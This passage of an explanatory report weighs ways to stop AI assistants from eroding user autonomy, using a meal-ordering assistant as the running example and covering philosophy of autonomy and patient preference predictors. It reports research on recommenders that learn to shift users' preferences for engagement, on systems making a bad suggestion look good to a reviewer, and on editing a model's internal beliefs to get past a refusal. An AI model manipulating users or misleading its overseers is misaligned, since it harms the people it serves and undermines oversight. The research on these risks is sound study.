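Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users over ten-step histories. They compared recommenders that planned over many steps with one that considered only the next step:

| Preferences used to score the items | Long planning | Long planning with penalty | One step, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.71 |
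| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.99 |
| Under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.01 |

The unpenalised long-term planner gave users things they liked by the end but would not have liked at the start. The penalty largely fixed this but lowered the engagement score in the first row by 30 per cent. The test favoured the method, because the researchers judged the penalised system on the same three scores it had trained on and had designed the simulation to reward shifting some preferences.

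In practice, a company would have to train the recommender on a model of its users. When the researchers did this, the penalty still helped, raising the total of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. But the unpenalised system's total was 7.17 when estimated with the learned model, more than twice its true value. A company that relied on such estimates could correctly identify the safer recommender and still underestimate how much the unpenalised one changed people.

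Choosing the baseline is harder than computing the penalty. If the baseline is the user's initial preferences, every change is suspect. If the assistant introduced its user to a Korean stew that she now loves, the penalty would apply to that change just as it does to dessert. A random menu as the baseline allows for some change, but it depends on what the restaurants on the app sell. If most of them sell fried food, a growing taste for fried food will look natural. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

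The penalty also depends on a forecast of how suggestions would change each customer, which a seller could misuse.

### Planning only a short way ahead

A designer can also shorten the training horizon, so that only results that arrive soon count. This discourages slow campaigns, such as turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe three effects. The system cannot learn influence that takes longer than the horizon. It also has less time to regain the reward it gives up while influencing someone. But it ignores harm that appears later, which can make some kinds of influence more attractive.

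Clickbait is an example of delayed harm, since it gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period may learn to avoid it. This was one of the reasons YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods.

The meal assistant could face both problems, and no single time horizon is safe for both. Suppose a late dessert offer earns two dollars tonight but costs fifty cents a week for the next eight weeks because it annoys the user. A system that counts only tonight's sales will send the offer, and one that counts two months of sales will not. Now suppose building up her dessert habit costs two dollars tonight and earns an extra fifty cents a week for the next twelve weeks. The system that counts only tonight's sales will leave her habits alone, but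 one that counts three months will try to change them.

In the simulation from 2022, the one-step recommender pushed users' preferences in the same direction as the long-term planner, though less far. Training can also favour long-term influence in a system that is rewarded only for immediate results. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, a recommender earned its reward from immediate clicks, but every ten steps the training program replaced the worst versions with copies of the best. This favoured versions whose users had become more loyal and more predictable. A meal company that tests several assistants for six months and keeps the most profitable one would select for long-term influence in the same way, even if each assistant optimised only for tonight's order.

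A short horizon also prevents useful planning. If the user asks for help eating less sugar by the summer, an assistant rewarded only for tonight's satisfaction gains little by starting. *MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep some foresight. The system still trains on immediate reward, but an overseer adds a bonus for actions that seem likely to help later. A reviewer at the meal company could approve smaller desserts this week as a step towards the summer goal. Training would not encourage a long-term strategy that the reviewer could not understand, because it would earn no extra approval. The system could still learn to make a single bad suggestion look good to the reviewer. *MONA* accepts this risk because cheating in a single step is easier to deal with than cheating spread over many steps.

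### Letting people see and edit the model

Showing a person what a system has concluded about her gives her a chance to correct a conclusion or forbid its use, but it does not by itself restrict the system. Showing these conclusions is simple when the profile is a written list. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues tried to show guesses that exist only in a chatbot's internal activity.

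The TalkTuner dashboard ran alongside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot that is now several generations old. After each user message, the program added a hidden, unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is". Probes read the chatbot's internal activity at the end of that sentence, and the dashboard displayed its apparent guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social status, with a percentage for each. The user could then set a value, such as male for gender, and the program applied it by adding a set of numbers to the chatbot's internal activity while it wrote its next answer.

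The edits changed the answers. For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then matched each pair of answers to the settings that produced them, and was right 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Some of the changes were harmful. The chatbot had listed direct flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's social status to low, it said there were none.

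Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six exchanges, the dashboard's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over the whole conversation, the guesses were right 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women. Participants used the controls to look for bias, and nearly half found some. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan when he lowered the setting for his social status. A woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that these settings did not match who she was. Participants generally wanted to keep the dashboard, although five said the guesses were uncomfortable to see.

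The study shows that people can use such controls to discover how a chatbot treats them. It is weaker evidence that the dashboard displays information the chatbot normally uses to produce its answers. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tested a related case, an internal feature that is more active when a language model does not recognise a name. Setting the feature very high raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent, but a high value within its normal range made no clear difference. Moving a slider on a dashboard could likewise change the answers even if the value it controls had little effect on them before.

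How well a probe works also depends on its training data. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on messages that openly stated facts about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on that kind of conversation. The researchers also found that changing a model's belief about a user's intentions could change whether it refused the same harmful request. So a company could not safely let users edit every belief, because some users would do so to get around a refusal.

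### What people want to do with inferences about them

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Their tool extracted facts from each person's messages, drew inferences from those facts and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants each rated about twelve inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. They chose half of the inferences themselves, and the tool chose the other half as especially sensitive.

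Most people were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average and judged 77 per cent of the inferences accurate, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Average comfort was 1.74 for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those that felt intrusive but unsurprising. The tool suggested that one woman might be socially isolated. She did not dispute it, but had not expected the system to work it out from what she had written.

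Participants wanted different remedies for different problems. They wanted to prevent inferences from material they had shared only to get a task done. One had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. They wanted to correct inferences that were wrong or that generalized too far from a single request. When an inference was accurate but private, some were content to let the system keep it as long as nobody else could use it. They also wanted some inferences to expire when the task ended.

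Comfort differed widely between recipients. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 when ChatGPT's provider used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when an outside tool used it to act on the person's behalf. The survey always asked about the recipient and the purpose together, so these figures do not separate their effects. The participants were few, fairly young and familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT itself may draw different ones.

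These results are a reason to give the meal assistant's user separate controls rather than a single switch for personalisation. She might see the line "orders dessert when tired, based on eight of your last ten evening orders". She could also see and correct the conclusion that she likes sushi, which she once ordered for a guest. She could delete the dessert line, or keep it for reminders and forbid its use in offers. Forbidding that use could stop the offer at a quarter to nine, which path-specific training would allow, but only if she finds the setting and the company respects it.

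Seeing the profile may not be enough to protect her while the assistant is persuading her. In the virtual-reality study, telling people about the body measurements did not clearly reduce the chatbot's effect on their opinions. The forum post *How should AI alignment and autonomy preservation intersect in practice?* asks whether assistants should also disclose their nudges. In the dessert example, the assistant would tell her why the offer arrived when it did.

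### Asking before acting

Requiring the assistant to ask before acting limits pre-emption, but each question takes some of the user's time, so a designer has to decide when asking is worth that time.

Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants dessert. Adding one that she doesn't want costs her $F$, leaving out one that she does want costs her $M$, and answering a question costs her $k$. If the assistant adds dessert without asking, her expected loss is $(1-p)F$. If it leaves dessert out, her expected loss is $pM$. Assuming that her answer would be reliable, the assistant should ask when $k$ is smaller than both losses, which means when

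$$\frac{k}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{F}.$$

With the earlier costs of 2 for an unwanted dessert, 1 for a missing one and 0.2 for a question, the assistant should ask whenever it is between 20 and 90 per cent sure that she wants dessert. The range depends heavily on the costs:

| Situation | $F$ | $k$ | Ask when $p$ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cannot change the order | 2 | 0.2 | 20% and 90% |
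| She can remove the dessert with one tap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20% and 33% |
| A wrong dessert could set off her nut allergy | 1,000 | 0.2 | 20% and 99.98% |
| She values making the choice herself at 0.15 | 2 | 0.05 | 5% and 97.5% |

In the last row, the value she places on choosing for herself offsets most of the inconvenience of being asked. If she valued choosing for herself at more than 0.2, the assistant should always ask.

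Her answer may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a simple case in which every mistake counts as a loss of 1. The assistant should ask only if its chance of being wrong without asking is greater than the loss assigned to the question plus the chance that her answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong without asking, and a question counts as a loss of 0.05. If her answers on Sunday morning are wrong 10 per cent of the time, asking is worthwhile, because 0.30 is more than 0.15. If her answers late on Thursday go against what she wants 35 per cent of the time, asking then would make things worse, because 0.30 is less than 0.40. This assumes that the assistant knows which answers to trust, and the theorem cannot supply that knowledge.

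*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to tasks with many possible answers. Its agent lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it simulates the likely replies and estimates how much they would improve its decision. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts.

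The method was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, without the tuning that the alternatives needed. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one test with a penalty of 0.2 per question, Gemini scored −0.96, although never asking would have scored zero. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

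Acting first can be better than asking if the user can easily correct the result. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares asking now with acting and being corrected later. It asked fewer clarifying questions when simulated users could correct its answers. In cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents also asked fewer questions when given more time to think, so a more capable assistant may not ask more often unless its designers make it weigh the value of asking.

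In the most recent tests, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6, customer-service tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Limiting them to between one and three reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task reward. The measure of attention gave more weight to questions that were hard to read or that the model could have answered itself. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, the measure matched human judgements of which took more effort 75 per cent of the time.

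Checking each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13 per cent, with little loss of reward. Without the memory, checking made the results worse. An assistant can therefore interrupt people less if it remembers more about them, so a strict limit on data would lead to more questions.

The timing of an interruption also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which it affected how well people did their tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, and an agent can save some of that attention by first looking for the answer itself. The meal assistant could check for itself whether a restaurant is open, and hold its question about dessert until the user opens the app in the morning.

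A badly timed question can act as a sales pitch. If the assistant asks her "Would you like your usual brownie?" at a quarter to nine, when she is hungriest, it suggests a brownie as well as asking for her preference. A rule that the assistant must ask first would permit this, so the designer also has to limit when and how it asks.

A designer could combine several of these methods. The company could train the meal assistant without credit for changing its user's tastes, let her forbid offers based on tiredness, and have it ask about dessert in the morning. Each method has its own cost:

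| Method | Harm it addresses | Cost in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Changing her tastes because the change will pay later | Little accuracy lost in simulation, but no credit for helping her develop a taste she would welcome |
| Penalty for preference shifts | Large changes in her tastes, including side effects | 30% less engagement in one simulation, and fewer welcome discoveries |
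| Short planning horizon | Slow campaigns to change her habits | No help with long-term goals, and more offers that she later resents |
| Visible and editable model | Wrong or unwelcome conclusions, and uses she did not agree to | Her time, and less suitable suggestions when she removes something useful |
| Asking before acting | Acting on a wrong guess or before she has chosen | Interruptions, or 6 to 14% of task reward when a limit keeps questions to between one and three |

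## What kind of autonomy should designers protect, and at what cost?

Whether a limit on the meal assistant is worthwhile depends on what the user would lose without it. Suppose the assistant has no sales target, sends no offers and never manipulates her, but it predicts her choices so accurately that one Thursday it orders her dinner without asking. The fried chicken that arrives is exactly what she would have ordered, at the same price, and she saves a minute. Philosophers disagree about whether she has lost anything, because they disagree about what makes a choice a person's own.

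### The dinner she would have ordered anyway

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looks for the answer in how a person's desires relate to one another. Wanting to eat chicken is a first-order desire. People also have desires about their desires, and someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Of the two addicts mentioned earlier, the unwilling one wants his wish to abstain to move him, and the willing one wants his craving to move him. Frankfurt calls a third addict a wanton. He may feel torn, but he does not care which desire moves him. None of the three can stop, so none has a free will in Frankfurt's sense. But the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

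On this account, ordering the chicken unasked seems harmless, because if the user is content to want fried chicken on Thursdays, she has the will she wants. Frankfurt even holds that someone who has unknowingly lost the freedom to act on her desires can have a will as free as before. But an assistant that orders exactly what she would have chosen will also order the dessert she wishes she didn't want, so a perfect forecast helps satisfy a desire she would rather not act on. Leaving the dessert out would give her the result she prefers, though Frankfurt thinks a person feels a lack of freedom when her will matches her second-order volitions only by "happy chance" and not through her own doing.

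Critics ask why desires about desires should have any special authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) explains that oppression or manipulation can distort them as easily as any other desires. An assistant that praised convenience for a year could change both its user's cravings and what she thinks of them. If her approval of a desire then needs approval from a higher level, the series never ends. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment ends it, because someone who wholly wants to be moved by a desire has no further question to settle. That may stop the regress, but the commitment could still be a product of manipulation.

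John Christman's account therefore includes a desire's history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he starts from the fact that nobody creates her own will from nothing. According to his conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

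By this test, two women could enjoy the same chicken equally and differ in autonomy. One learned to love it in her grandmother's kitchen, and the other came to love it after an assistant put it at the top of her menu for six months. The second woman may still pass, since many people wouldn't mind learning where a taste came from. She fails if she would have resisted had she noticed what was happening, or if she went along only because the suggestions came when she was too tired to think. Mele points out that the rationality condition covers only past reflection, so someone could pass while unable to think clearly about the desire now. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality too.

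Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, summarise Christman's later version, in which the test is whether a person would feel alienated from her basic values and commitments after sustained reflection on them and on how she came to have them. She would be alienated if she could not fit them into an acceptable story of her life. Order histories cannot show whether she would feel this way. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, argues that finding out whether a system manipulates people requires giving them a chance to reflect and then seeing whether they endorse their decisions. The meal company could show its user how her orders had changed over six months and ask whether she was happy with the change.

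Relational accounts of autonomy also consider a person's social position. Rubel and colleagues, discussing the philosopher Marina Oshana's version, describe a woman called Bari who lives in an isolated community with little money. Her family expects her to cook, care for relatives and obey her husband, but she can decide how to do these things. She has local autonomy, over particular decisions, but lacks global autonomy, over the shape of her life, even if she has come to embrace what her family expects.

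A relational theorist would consider the user's relationship with the company as well as the dinner itself. If the user can correct the order, complain to someone who can change things, or easily switch to another service, one unasked meal hardly affects her position. If the same company also runs her calendar, shopping and messages, and she would have to start again with nothing if she left, she depends on its goodwill even if it gets every order right. The usual objection is that relational accounts favour some ways of living over others. Someone who freely joins a strict religious order puts herself under other people's authority, and it seems presumptuous to conclude that she no longer governs her own life. It could be just as presumptuous to conclude this about a user who happily leaves everything to her assistant.

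In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) thinks that the word "autonomy" covers two concerns. Non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments. Sovereignty means having the final say on matters that are one's own to decide. In his example, his daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and he appreciates her concern. But whether to salt his food is his decision, so once he insists, her refusal violates his sovereignty.

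The distinction matters for prediction because hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would have agreed to if asked, can satisfy only one of the two concerns. It can show that an action fits a person's commitments, which can address non-alienation, but it can never satisfy sovereignty, because the person has not actually decided anything. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking. The assistant's user may feel the same about her dinner. If so, the assistant needs her permission, and a more accurate forecast is no substitute. She could give permission in advance, for example by telling the assistant on Monday to order whenever it is sure.

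The table applies these accounts to three versions of the order, and shows what she loses in each.

| Account | Chicken she endorses, sent unasked | The same chicken, with her standing permission | Dessert she would have ordered but wishes she didn't want, sent unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Nothing | Nothing | The wrong desire wins |
| History (Christman) | Nothing, unless she would object to how she got the taste | The same | Probably something, since she may feel alienated from the desire |
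| Relational (Oshana) | Something, if she depends too much on the company | The same, unless she can easily withdraw permission | The same as for the chicken |
| Non-alienation (Enoch) | Nothing | Nothing | Something, if eating less sugar is a deep commitment |
| Sovereignty (Enoch) | Her say | Nothing | Her say |

Sovereignty is also the kind of autonomy that takes the least knowledge to protect, because the assistant can ask for the user's permission while knowing almost nothing about her. To protect her from alienation, the assistant has to learn which desires she endorses, and perhaps how she came to have them. A strict limit on data would therefore interfere less with respecting her decisions than with helping her live by her commitments.

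### Constraint, goal or part of welfare

Designers who agree on what autonomy is still have to decide what to do when it conflicts with something else. One option is to treat it as a constraint that rules out some actions regardless of the good they would do. Laitinen and Sahlgren take roughly this view, arguing that a system ought not to pursue its aim, whatever that is, in ways that damage human autonomy.

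The best argument for a constraint is that a system will trade away anything it is allowed to trade when it calculates a net benefit. If an assistant treats autonomy as one quantity among many, it might lie to its user tonight because the lie would leave her with more options next year. A constraint also doesn't require an estimate of her welfare. Engineers can more easily test whether a system ever places an unauthorised order than whether it has correctly weighed her freedom against her health.

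A constraint that nothing can override gives bad results in emergencies. Enoch adapts an example from John Stuart Mill in which a walker is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a bystander who does not share the walker's language has no time to explain the danger. Most people would hold the walker back. Similarly, an assistant should probably pause an order that contains nuts if its user has a severe nut allergy and may not have noticed them. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that weightier considerations can override the duty to respect autonomy. If any large enough benefit counted as weightier, the constraint would amount to giving autonomy a lot of weight in a trade-off. Designers could avoid this by listing the exceptions in advance and keeping them narrow, such as immediate and serious danger that the person seems not to know about.

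On Laitinen and Sahlgren's view, a meal assistant cannot literally respect anyone, because only moral agents have duties and current AI systems are not moral agents. A heart ought to pump blood and a clock ought to show the time, but neither has a duty to do it. In the same way, an AI system ought not to obstruct people's autonomy, but the duties belong to the people who design, sell, maintain, use and regulate it. Laitinen and Sahlgren work out what the system ought to be like by asking what a moral agent in its place would owe people. One difference is that a person need not sacrifice herself for others, while a machine presumably has no right to protect itself.

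This is a sensible way to keep the moral demands without pretending that software has attitudes, and it prevents a company from blaming its product. But it doesn't solve a problem raised by Laitinen and Sahlgren's own account, which treats recognition from other people as part of autonomy. A machine could avoid everything a disrespectful person would do and still recognise nobody. That hardly matters for one dinner, but it could matter for someone whose job applications, medical appointments and benefit claims all go through automated systems, because she might rarely meet anyone who could recognise her.

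Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, would make autonomy a goal. They use the word "agency", which they define as having valuable goals available in the future and being able to achieve them. They worry about AI systems that aim to do what people approve of, because making people's aims simpler can be an easier way to win approval than solving their problems. They would therefore have a system choose the action $a$ that maximises

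$$E[H(a)] + K(a),$$

where $H(a)$ is how highly a person would rate the action and $K(a)$ scores its effect on the future agency of everyone concerned.

Simulations by Mitelut and colleagues show how agency could disappear without anyone intending it. A simulated person repeatedly chose among four options with the same long-run average reward. At each step, random influences from the world changed how much the person valued each option. Over 10,000 steps, the person chose all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most and slightly raised that option's value. This increase was one two-hundredth the size of the random influences, but the person increasingly chose a single option.

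Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes the same way. If random pushes are typically 1 in size, 10,000 of them usually leave a value about 100 from where it started, because most cancel out. A nudge of 0.005 towards one option each time would add 50. When the AI used only the person's initial values, the effect was weaker but remained. A fixed cap on how far the AI could change an option's value preserved the choices, which Mitelut and colleagues call a trivial result. The simulation shows that the effect is possible, not that it is likely, because it assumes that values drift freely, while real people get bored and return to old favourites.

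It also gives the best argument for treating autonomy as a goal rather than a constraint. A constraint applies to one action at a time, and no single nudge in the simulation would break any reasonable rule. The loss shows up only when someone measures the person's options over thousands of steps.

Scoring those options is difficult. Suppose a woman has two goals, each worth 5, and an action would raise one to 12 and make the other impossible. The total would rise from 10 to 12, so a system that only added up values would take the action. To discourage this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor. But an impossible goal is worth zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so the score stays at 12 and the penalty fails in the case it was meant for. Subtracting a penalty based on the size of the loss would work better. Even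 a penalty equal to the loss would reduce the score to 7, below the original 10.

A more serious objection is that Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, and they want AI systems to do more of the judging because people cannot foresee all the effects of an action. An AI would then decide which of a woman's options were worth keeping. It might protect her chance to learn the piano but not her access to the dessert menu. They even accept that AI systems might promote well-being better by choosing people's goals than by following their intentions. Such an assistant could increase her agency, as they define it, while taking away her say. Measures of empowerment don't require judging her goals, but they work poorly for someone who wants fewer options. Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical start,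 which would help with serious abuses but not with most everyday choices.

Autonomy could instead be one part of a good life. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, holds that an autonomous life is better for being autonomous, other things being equal. He imagines someone who ends up in a career without ever choosing it, and a cult member who follows the leader's detailed rules exactly. Their lives may contain much that is good, but they don't direct those lives themselves. Mill similarly called autonomy an element of well-being.

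This view makes sense of ordinary trade-offs. A woman might let the assistant choose her dinners so that she has more time to think about whether to change jobs, and this could give her more control over her life as a whole. The view also lets designers count the value she places on choosing for herself, as in the earlier calculation of when the assistant should ask.

The objection to treating autonomy as only a part of welfare is that a large enough benefit would always justify overruling a person's choice. Enoch's daughter may well improve his life on balance by withholding the salt from him. On this view, he must either insist that this pinch of salt matters enormously or admit that she is right. Neither seems correct. He is entitled to the salt because the decision is his, even if it raises his blood pressure.

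These arguments support treating the parts of autonomy differently. The user's say over her own affairs works best as a constraint with a few narrow exceptions, though this means the system will occasionally have to ask her a question and she will sometimes make a choice she regrets. Living by her commitments fits better as a part of her welfare, because people do trade it against convenience and privacy. Designers should probably monitor the range of her options over months but not try to maximise it, since nobody has a good measure of it. To monitor it, the company would have to keep some record of her choices and compare her with users who get a plain menu.

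### Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

Paternalism means interfering with someone against her will for her own good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether an act is paternalistic depends on the reason for it, so the same act can be paternalistic in one case and not in another. A doctor who gives a conscious patient a blood transfusion she has refused, because he thinks it is best for her, is acting paternalistically. If she is unconscious and he gives it because she would have wanted it, he is trying to follow her will.

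Doctors often ask a relative or friend, called a surrogate, to decide as an incapacitated patient would have. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same questions about hypothetical treatments. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly only 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates did no better when patients had chosen them or discussed their wishes with them beforehand.

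In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use surveys to estimate, from facts such as age, sex and medical condition, which treatment a patient would want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model adapted to one patient using her own writing, medical records and past decisions. They argued that such a system was technically feasible and ethically desirable, but they did not test one on patients.

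A more accurate predictor could still be worse for some patients. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with some condition would refuse a breathing machine and 20 would want it. A program that always predicted refusal would be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for surrogates, but it would be wrong about all 20 patients who wanted the machine. Surrogates who were equally accurate with both groups would be right about roughly 14 of those 20. Whether a personalised predictor works or only appears to therefore matters most for patients with unusual wishes.

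The digital twins are weak at predicting how one person differs from others, which is some reason for caution. But newer models with years of someone's private messages might do much better. A person's treatment decisions may also be easier to predict from what she has said about her faith or her fear of dependence than her laboratory choices are from her survey answers.

Philosophers have also objected that even an accurate predictor might fail to respect patients' autonomy. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that a population-level predictor relies on bare statistics. It would be troubling to withhold treatment from a woman because most people of her age and religion refuse it, much as it would be to convict a man because most people like him are guilty. Stephen John had raised a related worry in 2014, that such a predictor might put patients into categories they wouldn't accept as relevant.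 A woman who cares about seeing her grandchildren might be dismayed to learn that her doctors had relied on her postcode to predict her wishes.

In 2022 E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler replied to autonomy-based criticisms like these and concluded that they were not reasons to reject a predictor. Another reply uses Enoch's distinction between evidence for a decision and what makes it right. Someone who asks what Jesus would do may treat the answer only as good evidence of what is right, without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Similarly, a patient's postcode could be evidence of what she values, while the reason for her treatment would be that it fits her commitments. The personalised version also partly answers the complaint about bare statistics, because it uses the patient's own words.

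Enoch's account also explains why doctors should care what a patient would have chosen, and not only what is good for her. He imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist whose religion leads her to refuse transfusions. Even if her doctor thinks her religious reasons are bad, he has a reason not to transfuse her, because the refusal comes from her deepest commitments. If she had refused only because of an anxiety she did not identify with, Enoch thinks there would be no serious problem with treating her once she was unconscious.

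Predicting a patient's choice is not the same as her making it, so a predictor cannot give her sovereignty. This matters less while she is unconscious, because she cannot have the last word then anyway. But she could have it earlier if the hospital asked patients at admission whether they want a predictor consulted, which records it may use, and whether its prediction should outweigh a relative's judgment. Some patients will care more about having a daughter decide than about getting the treatment they would have chosen. If the hospital follows a patient's instructions, she has exercised her autonomy even if she would have picked a different treatment.

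It is also unclear what the predictor should predict. Enoch describes a man deeply committed to Christian Science who, if he were awake and facing death, would give in and ask for a transfusion. If the man is conscious and asks for it, Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give it to him. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion but his hypothetical consent counts in favour, and Enoch says he does not know which should prevail. A model trained to predict what people would say at the time will recommend the transfusion, while one trained to predict what follows from their deepest values will not. As in the dessert case, more accurate prediction will not settle which of these the model should predict.

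A fair trial would start with patients who can still speak for themselves. Researchers would record which treatments they want, then have their surrogates, a population-level predictor and a personalised predictor each predict the answers. They would ask the patients again some months later to measure how consistent their answers are. They should report separate figures for patients with unusual wishes, and count mistakes that would end a life separately from those that would prolong one against the patient's will.

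A predictor becomes a tool for paternalism if doctors use it to overrule a patient who can decide for herself. If she says she wants a breathing machine and the model gives a 90 per cent chance that she would normally refuse it, her doctors might reasonably check that she has understood the question, but they should not override her choice because of the prediction.

### Is autonomy too vague, or overrated?

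Some sceptics doubt that designers can protect something that nobody has defined. Prunkl found that AI guidelines often call for respect for autonomy but use the word in quite different senses or without defining it. Protecting voters from covert manipulation and giving the passenger of a driverless car control over its main functions both protect autonomy, but they require entirely different measures.

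Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own and do not result from manipulation or distortion. Agency means that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. Developers can therefore ask separately whether a system distorts what people believe or want without good reason, and whether it takes away important freedoms, opportunities or decisions. Prunkl accepts that someone still has to say which influences are permissible and which options matter.

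Her division answers the complaint about vagueness fairly well, because a word with several meanings becomes usable once people say which one they intend. The competing theories also agree more than the disputes between them suggest. Most would object to the half-price dessert offer at a quarter to nine, because it strengthens a desire that the customer does not want to win, reaches her when she is least able to reflect, and uses the company's power over her. Only sovereignty might allow it, since she still has the last word. A designer can rule out offers like this without deciding which theory is right about the chicken case.

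Some of the vagueness remains, and it can mislead designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Buss's argument that acting on a whim sometimes expresses a person's deepest cares better than a choice she has examined critically. For example, a woman who suddenly orders her late father's favourite noodles may be expressing her love for him. A designer who assumes that reflective choices are always more autonomous than impulsive ones might build an assistant that makes its user pause before every order.

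The other sceptical position is that autonomy is a clear concept, but protecting it means protecting bad choices that reduce people's welfare. Sarah Conly, whose work the encyclopedia cites, stresses the systematic biases in human reasoning. If people regularly misjudge how to get what they want, it is not obvious why others should defer to them. And if people differ in how much they have of the abilities autonomy requires, more paternalism may be justified towards those who have less. An assistant with a year of someone's order history might predict better than she can which choices she will regret.

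The encyclopedia's reply is that anyone above a basic threshold of competence deserves to make her own mistakes, and that something is lost when she is overruled, even justifiably. A paternalist could accept this and still think the loss is worth it. He is sometimes right about large, irreversible mistakes that the person herself would want to avoid, as the example of the unstable bridge shows.

A better reply is that AI systems may not know enough to overrule people. To overrule someone for her own good, an assistant has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it cannot do this from her behaviour alone. An assistant that refuses her the dessert may be right that it is a temptation, or it may be mistakenly denying her one of her few weekly pleasures. It could also repeat the mistake with millions of users, and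 its owner may profit from a particular idea of what is good for them. These are reasons to leave decisions with people even if autonomy has no value of its own. They are weaker when the danger is obvious, as with the nut allergy, and would weaken further if assistants became much better at understanding people.

People can also protect themselves from their own bad choices without giving anyone else the power to overrule them. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving but first makes sure that he could not act on it. The dessert lock described earlier is similar. If the meal assistant's user sets the lock on Sunday and the assistant refuses her request on Thursday, it is carrying out her own decision, so it is not being paternalistic in the way Enoch's daughter is when she withholds the salt.

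She may still change her mind on Thursday and demand the brownie. Sovereignty gives her the final decision, but she is the same person on both days, so it doesn't determine which day's choice should prevail. The assistant could ask her on Sunday how hard the lock should be to open. If she chose a twenty-minute wait, it would hold Thursday's order for that long and then do as she said.

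## What do laws, companies and current assistants do now?

European law mostly lets a company predict what a customer will do and restricts how it acts on the prediction. The exceptions are some predictions about crime, emotions and sensitive facts such as health. AI companies' own rules for how their models should treat users go further than the law in some respects, but in recent tests models often failed to follow them when a user pressed for an answer.

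### Practices that the AI Act bans

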